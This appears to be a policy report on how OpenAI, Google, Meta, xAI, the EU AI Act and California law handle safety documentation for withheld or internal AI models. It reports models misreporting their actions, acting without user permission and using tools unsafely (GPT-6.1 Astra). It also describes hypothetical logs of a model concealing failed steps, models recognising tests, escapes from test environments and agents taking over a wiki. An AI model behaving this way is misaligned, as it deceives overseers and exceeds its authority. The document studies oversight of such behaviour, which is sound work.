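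However, OpenAI wrote that such documentation *should* be required and called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. An engineer who found a new problem in a finished model could not cite them as a reason to update its safety documentation.

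Some of OpenAI's recommendations would help a developer write a supplement later. OpenAI suggests storing transcripts of its agents' work so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them. It also recommends measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a level at which this blocks further progress. A developer that had tracked this from the start would know which results to distrust if a model later turned out to have recognised its tests.

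In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

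The review before internal deployment is the most valuable part for a withheld model because it assesses the model in the setting where people will use it. OpenAI had already described a similar step, an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

But a review on entry doesn't guarantee another one later. A model that OpenAI keeps at the internal stage may never reach the next review, because it never advances. Monitoring will probably catch some new problems, and OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage. But it has firmly stated only that a model needs a review to move forward. It commits to less on the Safety Advisory Group, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. An expiry date on each internal approval would close most of this gap, and British offshore operators already work with something similar.

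### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day OpenAI published the safety-case guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan.

In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it performed worse in two safety evaluations but does not name them. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, and it relied on external tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent with hard tasks and preventing unauthorised actions.

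Most of this account comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke to the Journal. Rai reported that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. OpenAI also said that Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

The public therefore knows why OpenAI shelved the model, which is more than many companies disclose about a cancelled product. But the public has no scores or test descriptions, and Jain's reported remarks don't make clear whether employees kept using the model. The wording about misreported actions could mean that the model occasionally left out a minor step or that it regularly lied about serious failures.

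As of the start of December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra or any later account of its test results. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November included an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card covering a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but none covering GPT-6.1 Astra. The November post on managing risk mentions GPT-6.1 Astra only as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

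This silence is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments. The framework's requirements inside the company are less clear. OpenAI shelved the model because it exceeded its authority and described its own work inaccurately, and neither fault is one of the three tracked capabilities. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as good at hacking, OpenAI needs safeguards for it even if it is never released, and the test results are directly relevant to whether those safeguards work, because a model that conceals its actions is harder to monitor.

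The phrase "more time" also suggests that OpenAI has postponed the release rather than abandoned it. The company reportedly planned further training on the same base model, the underlying model that developers turn into a product through later training. If so, developers can still use the September results to see what the new training has to correct, and reviewers can use them as a baseline for judging whether it has. A lower rate of deception in the next version would be weak evidence of improvement if the company had also changed the tests.

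Under the September guidelines, OpenAI should have structured documentation before it continues that training, but it called those guidelines aspirational. The review before external deployment is a firmer requirement. That review would be the natural point to publish what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and how OpenAI fixed it, even if the resulting model has a different name. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-2, publishing evidence about the model before releasing it. The reason to publish sooner is the one OpenAI gave for its incident reports, that examples of misalignment may help other developers find problems they are about to encounter.

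### Four outside assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The assessors will get "deep access" to internal models and systems, a phrase quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, this can include unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code and monitoring records.

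According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. One of the four claims it will test is that models have not attempted this during internal use. A safety case for an internal model would depend on this kind of claim, which could become false at any time.

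METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may see documentation from the safety cases. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

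Apollo promises to publish two reports and to explain any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. On paper, these terms are better than those METR accepted for its review of Anthropic's August report, because Anthropic had the right to veto that review.

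The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee has said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Late evidence about an internal model often begins as an engineer's observation, like the biologists' memorandum at Elk Creek. This rule makes such observations hard to publish until somebody finds supporting documents.

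Critics immediately objected that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the magazine describes appear in the companies' own announcements.

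Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face, also called the arrangement a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations, given what Altman had already promised. The three may well be angry with their former employer, but they know better than most outsiders how easily a company can hide something from an investigator.

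OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy those commitments. He welcomes the work and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that short pilots without access to OpenAI's internal chat are nothing like employee-level access, and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An assessor checking this could ask when staff first saw a problem and whether anyone updated the file, which readers cannot learn from a public report.

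Transluce can test OpenAI's unreleased models and read the safety case documents, but according to Mowshowitz it cannot publicly share results about internal-only models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests missed something important in a shelved model, only OpenAI will learn which model it was and what the tests missed.

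## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks for severe risks, and each company promises to revise its framework as models and knowledge change. A company can keep that promise without updating its assessment of any particular model, so someone asking about a withheld model needs to know whether the company has also promised to update its assessment of that model.

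### What twelve companies promised to update

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 developers in December 2025. All 12 developers promised to update the policy itself. All except Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI also addressed when or how often they test their models. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions METR used, so the counts are a year out of date.

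The nine commitments on testing differ a good deal. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to check its models at least every six months for gains from fine-tuning and tools added after initial training. Amazon committed to retesting deployed models before major updates. Magic, which builds coding models, promised a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities only once its models passed 50 per cent on a coding benchmark.

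Naver's and Microsoft's checks could cover a withheld model because, like the scheduled reviews of British offshore installations, they don't require a new incident or launch. Amazon's retest depends on both a deployment and an update, so it would not cover a model in storage.

A developer could retest a model on schedule, learn something new and still not update its written argument that the model is safe. METR's comparison has no separate category for revising a model's assessment, which suggests that promises to do so were not a standard part of these policies.

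### When Google requires a safety case

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. If a model has reached one of them, Google adds a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, which call for a risk assessment but no safety case. Google may therefore have no safety case to update for a model that conceals failed steps but has not reached a critical level.

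Google treats internal use differently depending on the danger. For misuse, reviewers have to accept the remaining risk only before an external deployment, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address misuse by its own employees. For AI research and misalignment, their acceptance is also required before a "high-risk internal deployment", in which employees use a model for work that could enable a severe threat. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Because the requirement depends on the kind of work, a small team automating research would need a review even though thousands of employees drafting emails would not.

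Google may not know when a review is due for a model it never intends to release. It promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment. It can run its tests earlier, and for AI research it can look at how much its own work has sped up, but it makes no firm promise to fully assess a model that is only for internal use.

In the passage METR quotes from version 3.0 of the framework, Google promised to do a further risk assessment of later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities, until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 of the framework limits this promise to the external deployment of later model versions. Google still runs a lighter check on various versions of a model when it finishes a round of later-stage training.

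Once Google has a safety case, it submits material updates to the "appropriate governance function" for review. Google doesn't identify that body, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic name the people or panels responsible. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

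Google doesn't expressly limit safety case updates to released models, but most of the wording implies a release. The rule appears under "Post-deployment processes", and the evidence is supposed to come from post-market monitoring, including information about incidents. For misuse, the process applies only to external deployments, which excludes a model kept inside the company. It also applies to high-risk internal deployments for AI research and misalignment, so an incident among Google's own engineers could lead to an update. Even then, Google says only that it "may" update the safety case, though it does commit to having any material update reviewed.

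The framework's best provision for a withheld model is a promise of periodic misalignment risk assessments that take high-risk internal use into account. It covers models that may understand their surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. The assessments don't depend on a release or on anyone first deciding that the risk has grown, as Anthropic's 30-day rule does. But Google doesn't say how often it will do them and doesn't promise to publish the results.

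Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework has become inadequate or staff are not following it. It sets no comparable deadline for rechecking a model's safety case.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google said in May 2026 that it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. The model fell short at coding, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. In late June Google added more programming examples to the training data. The results were disappointing, and the company reportedly restarted training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners.

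On 11 August, *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. The claim that Google shelved the model comes from outside analysts, and the reason for the delay comes from the press. Neither article mentions a safety problem.

Google appears not to have published any safety test results for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its framework contains no promise to publish them. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but nothing reported about this model suggests it did. Poor coding is mild evidence that a model would also be poor at hacking, but it is very little evidence of whether the model describes its own work honestly.

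Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the risk. Partners may therefore have tested Gemini 3.5 Pro before any full assessment existed. 凤凰网 also reports that the model appeared for 30 minutes in July on Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. A user who posted a screenshot had completed one drawing test before the model disappeared. If Google put it there, it would be hard to call that a private release to selected testers.

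The relevance of the old findings depends on how far back Google went when it restarted training. Under the framework, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If Google repeated only the later stages of training, the earlier results would be a natural baseline for the next version. Starting from scratch would produce a new model, and Google would have no obligation to revisit the old documentation. It is unclear from the press reports which of these Google did.

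### Meta's risk levels

Meta released version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 and announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta rates each frontier model before adding safeguards, and the rating determines what the company may do next.

| Rating | When it applies | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Meta may deploy it |
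| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to one | Meta deploys it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to one, or deployment would uniquely enable one and the risk cannot be mitigated in that setting | Meta continues development only with completed assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |

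In the earlier version of Meta's framework that METR quotes, the measure at the critical level was "Stop development". Meta now calls it "Develop with Mitigations" and sets conditions for continuing development, though it still requires a halt in some circumstances. The critical level now includes dangers that arise during development itself, which the older definition did not mention.

Meta has made the clearest promise of the three companies to update a model's assessment. It publishes a preparedness report with each frontier release, describing the risks, tests, safeguards and reasons for the decision. It promises to update that report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment. Its examples include a major incident involving the model and a move from a closed deployment to an open release. This promise is very close to a duty to supplement, with a materiality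 test and no need for a new launch. However, a withheld model will usually have no report to update, because Meta writes these reports for releases. Meta can choose to publish one at any other time it considers appropriate.

Under a separate rule on internal use, Meta promises to regularly assess whether its own use of frontier models could lead to catastrophe and, "as appropriate", to send a summary to the relevant authorities. These summaries draw on monitoring as well as tests, so the next one should include the June logs of the model that concealed failed steps. The logs would also be relevant to a danger Meta names, that a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. A single discrepancy between March and June would not show a consistent failure, but it would be a reason to look for more discrepancies.

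Meta also promises faster updates, but only for an "unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities". If Meta discovered dishonesty in a model that was no more capable than before, an update would probably have to wait for the regular assessment.

Small modifications could also leave an old risk rating in place. If a change is not material, Meta presumes that the modified model has the same risk level as the original, even when the change increases a relevant capability. This is sensible when the change adds a single minor tool, but if engineers connect a withheld model to one company system after another, someone has to decide when the changes together become material.

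If Meta eventually releases a model, its preparedness report must include evidence from earlier internal use. Evidence from the June logs would then become public, possibly long after the engineers first read them.

### The delay of Muse

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed Muse by several months. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta used the time for further safety testing and security reviews. The article calls Muse a model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies it as Meta's personal AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf.

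Infobae's description fits the other evidence better. Meta announced Muse Spark in April with its own preparedness report. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, still described personal agents as upcoming products, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta therefore seems to have held back a product while releasing successive versions of a closely related model.

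This makes Muse a poor example of a withheld model, but evidence from an unreleased product can concern a model people already use. Suppose testers found that the agent opened files its user had told it to leave alone. If the software around the model caused this, Meta could fix that software and describe the problem when it launched the agent. If Muse Spark itself caused it, the fault might also affect people using the public version. Meta would then have to update the existing preparedness report if the fault materially changed the model's risk assessment.

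Zuckerberg's reported remarks include no test results or risk rating, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay produced evidence of this kind. Under the framework, the agent needs its own preparedness report at launch if the added tools and software materially increase capabilities in the areas Meta tracks. That report would be the obvious place to explain what Meta learned during the extra months.

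Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that companies can slow down voluntarily, because people will not use agents that ignore their wishes and companies face legal consequences if their models cause harm. These incentives are real for a product, but they give a company much less reason to update the safety documentation of a model it keeps internal, since that model has no customers to lose. Liability still matters if the model damages someone else's systems, but only if the victim can find out which model did it.

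### xAI's trigger points

The current framework from xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, took effect on 30 June 2026. It covers updates to evaluation reports but has no rule specifically for unreleased models. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) promised to keep reviewing the policy. METR found no commitment in that version on the timing of evaluations. xAI has since promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

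Between these assessments, xAI may run smaller tests to decide whether an evaluation report needs updating. The possible triggers it lists include a serious incident, the release of an updated model, riskier use of a model in xAI's own systems, and any reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has materially changed. The last of these would cover the June logs without anyone having to show that the model had become more capable.

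xAI's smaller tests are optional, so a model in storage would most likely come up only in the yearly assessment, and xAI does not specify whether that assessment includes models it has stopped using. xAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments, but it does not name who will review an updated report or commit to publishing it.

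## EU law: what applies before a model is placed on the market

The EU's AI Act also binds American developers that supply models in Europe, and they cannot rewrite it as they can their own safety frameworks. Most of the Act's duties for advanced models depend on the model being "placed on the market", which may never happen if the developer withholds it.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

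The main guide to this term is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's examples include providing access through a cloud service and installing a copy on a customer's own computers. A developer that gives a withheld model to a few selected partners in the EU may therefore have placed it on the market, even though the public cannot use it.

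The Act is much harder to apply to a purely internal model. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service.

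In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin would probably qualify. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might also qualify, but the guidelines do not define "essential".

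### Duties that begin earlier

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission about a model that the law presumes to be among the most advanced. This presumption currently applies once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and the notice can therefore arrive before the model exists.

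The Commission may thus know about a model that the developer later withholds, much as the FDA knows about a drug trial before the drug fails. But the notice mainly contains the amount of computing power and how the developer estimated it, so nothing in it needs correcting when the developer finds in the June logs that the model concealed failed steps. It is also unclear whether an exploratory model like Anthropic's Model 2 needs a notice at all, because the Commission's transitional advice for August 2025 referred to models that companies were training "with a view to placing" them on the market.

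One duty to update applies at this stage. A developer can argue in its notice to the Commission that the model will not be among the most advanced despite its size. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially or prove to have been substantially incomplete or wrong. A developer that forecast mediocre test scores and then trained an exceptional model would have to report this even if it had cancelled the release.

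The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the risks still exist and someone has to manage them. For the same reason, it would probably reject a claim that a model poses no systemic risk because the company is keeping it in-house.

The main duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, including test results, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission's guidelines require the Article 53 documentation for each model "placed on the market", but they require the Article 55 risk assessment for "each model throughout its entire lifecycle".

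The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and includes any later development by the same company. This is close to the programme view of US environmental law. However, Article 55's duties apply to providers, so a broad definition of the lifecycle does not settle whether a company owes them for a model it never supplies to anyone.

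### The dispute over internal deployment

Much of the disagreement concerns Recital 97. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves. Under the recital, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

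The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, took this to mean that models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption. That would bring many internal frontier models within the Act. But the example of internal use in the 2025 guidelines repeats only the conditions about essential services and people's rights. The Commission may have dropped its earlier reading or just left it out of the example.

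*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (Apollo Research, 2025) makes the fullest argument that the Act covers internal deployment. It relies partly on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for a company's own use in the Union (European Union, 2024). Engineers normally use a frontier model through a system with tools and permissions. Apollo argues that this system has been put into service, and that under Recital 97 the model inside it then counts as placed on the market.

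Apollo also considers the objection that, for general-purpose models, the Act's main scope provision mentions only placing on the market. The provision mentions putting into service only for AI systems. Apollo finds this objection unpersuasive because of Recital 97, but its argument then relies heavily on a recital to extend the operative text.

The other major obstacle is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo reads this exemption narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law to distinguish small-scale scientific experiments from research aimed at a product. Under this reading, a model built to study how deception arises could be exempt, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial chatbot would not be.

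This is a sensible reading of Article 2(6), but a developer could instead rely on the exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model, which covers research and development whether or not it is scientific. However, that exclusion applies "before" a model reaches the market, and it is unclear what that means for a model that never reaches it.

Kierans and colleagues emphasise that the EU AI Act bases its duties for frontier models on computing power and capability as well as on how people use the models. This supports oversight before release. They also warn that outside regulators could remain unaware of systems used only inside a company.

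Apollo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and contrasts it with California's law, which mentions internal use expressly. The argument that the Act applies is strongest when staff in the EU use the model. If all the engineers and servers are in California, a developer can argue that nothing has been put into service in the Union. Apollo suggests that the Act could still apply if people in the EU use the system's output, but that provision was written for AI systems, and it is less clear that it triggers the duties for models.

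### The Code of Practice during development

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by signing the voluntary EU Code of Practice, which offers a simple way to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for the most advanced models.

Several of these commitments begin during development. A signatory must have an approved safety framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must run lighter tests at points it can define by time, computing power, stage of development or access to new tools. At a minimum, it must carry out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

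The signatory can proceed with development or use only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under the glossary, use includes the signatory's own use of the model. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must take appropriate measures before proceeding, including safeguards and another assessment. Withholding the model from the market is one of the listed measures, but the signatory must still address the risks of using it internally.

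The security commitment lasts until the company securely deletes the weights or publishes them, so it covers stored models. It exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download.

### The test for updating a Model Report

The Model Report is tied more closely to release. A signatory creates it before placing a model on the market and gives the AI Office access, normally without redactions, by the time of placement. The report describes the model, its tests and safeguards, and how the company uses the model. In it, the signatory must also justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

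Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined".

The first part of this test does not require proof. If the grounds already exist, the signatory cannot avoid the duty by delaying a formal finding, as Anthropic can under its 30-day rule. The second part depends on whether the evidence still supports the argument in the report, so an update can be due even when the model is no more dangerous than before, for example because an important evaluation was faulty. The word "materially" excludes small errors that do not affect whether the argument holds.

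The Code's examples of sufficient grounds include a stated condition being met, a material change in the model's abilities or use, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Better testing methods can also be grounds if they suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

| Event | What the signatory owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes aware of grounds for an update | An updated Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
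| It approves the update internally | Access for the AI Office | Five business days |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, and will supply the changed version | A full risk assessment and an updated report | Before it supplies the change |
| Its model is among its most capable on the market | An updated report, unless an exception applies | At least every six months |

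The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver a report or update up to 15 business days late if the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The "reasonable amount of time" is the looser part of the timetable, because the five-day deadline starts only when the company has approved the update. A company could spend weeks on approvals, although a regulator, unlike readers of a voluntary policy, can challenge an unreasonable delay.

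A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. The first exception applies even if people have learned more about the unchanged model, in which case an update can be required only under the main test.

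The second exception could stop applying when a company withholds a model. If a developer skips an update because the model's successor is due to launch in three weeks, then cancels that launch, it no longer has that reason for skipping the update. The report on the older model should then be due again unless another exception applies, though the Code does not state this explicitly.

Signatories must also keep detailed records of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards up to date for the AI Office. They keep these records for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, so the period never begins for a model they do not supply. They keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later, so that period does not depend on placing the model on the market.

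### A model that never reaches the market

Suppose the developer with the March tests and the June logs has signed the Code. It cancelled the release before writing a Model Report, and only its own engineers use the model. On the narrow reading of the Act, it has no report to update and no duty to make six-monthly updates.

The Code's commitments on development and use are more helpful here. If the March tests showed unacceptable risks, the developer had to reduce them and reassess the model before letting engineers continue using it. After seeing the June logs, the developer should check whether that internal use is still acceptable. It might also have to review its overall safety framework, since a material change in even one model's tendencies or risks can justify a review. Any revised framework goes to the AI Office within five business days of approval, but it describes the company's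 methods and need not include the logs.

Deadlines are firmer for serious incidents. If the model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send a first report within five days of learning of that involvement. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The commitment covers the model's whole lifecycle. Concealed failures that cause no serious harm would not trigger these deadlines, although they might count as near misses.

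If the developer's internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the developer would have needed a Model Report from the beginning. It would also very likely have to update that report because of the June logs if the report assumed that the model described its work honestly.

### A model withdrawn after release

A model is placed on the market once, and withdrawing it later does not undo that. The Model Report already exists by then. Withdrawal ends the six-monthly duty, which covers only models available on the market. It also ends the commitment to post-market monitoring, which lasts only while the company makes the model available.

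The main test in Measure 7.6 has no such end date. If engineers keep using the withdrawn model and discover that it conceals failures, the discovery may undermine the report's justification as badly as it would have before the withdrawal. The Commission treats use of a model as part of the model's lifecycle, which supports a continuing duty to update. A developer's objection that the report justified a public product that no longer exists is weak when the report also had to describe the company's own use.

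The case for updating the safety documentation is weaker once neither the company nor its customers have a copy of the model, though records and unfinished incident reports would remain.

### A withheld model that casts doubt on a released one

Suppose the developer also sells an older model from the same family. The older model's Model Report relies on tests in which that model reported its work honestly. The June logs show that the withheld model passed the same tests but concealed failures in real work.

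The withheld and released versions may legally be the same model. If they come from the same pre-training run, the Commission treats the withheld version as part of the released model's lifecycle. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the versions the company uses as well as those it sells. The developer therefore cannot dismiss the logs as evidence about a separate, private model.

If the two models come from separate training runs, the withheld one may still be a "similar model", which the Code defines by materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. The Code expressly gives a near miss involving a similar model as an example of grounds for an update. The logs could also give reason to doubt the tests. If the withheld model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, the older model's good results become less convincing.

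The developer would not automatically have to update the released model's report. The concealment might depend on an ability that the older model lacks, and the developer could investigate before concluding that its justification still holds. But if the logs materially undermine the argument for the released model, the developer must update that model's report, whatever it decides about the withheld one. This is the clearest way in EU law for evidence about a withheld model to require a correction. However, the correction applies only to the released model's report, and the AI Office may learn only as much about the withheld model as the correction requires.

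### Signatories and enforcement since August 2026

By August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the Code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that summer that Meta had refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance by other means. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to compare their measures with the Code and explain the gaps. It has also warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

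The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but not these enforcement powers.

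The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a senior commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

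etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, linked the requests to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. That may be true of the safety questions, but the copyright questions had a different purpose.

According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the wiki its agents had taken over. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Four days later, the same spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

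Those powers are of little use against a model that is not on the market. Requests for information and access would help much more. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines partly support this, since they mention evaluations throughout the lifecycle, but a developer could still object that the Act does not cover a model it never intends to supply. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would let it check a developer's results instead of relying on the written report.

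The AI Office would first need to know there is something to ask about. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where employees and contractors of model providers can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer who had read the June logs could use it. The separate complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model would rarely help, because no other company builds on a model that its developer keeps in-house.

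## US state law: reports on internal use and the California case against OpenAI

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, so it depends less than EU law on whether the model ever reaches a market. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties below apply to "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

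SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. The definition therefore covers a withheld model whether engineers use it or only store it, although several of the duties are narrower.

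### Why a withheld model needs no transparency report

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party the model for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it.

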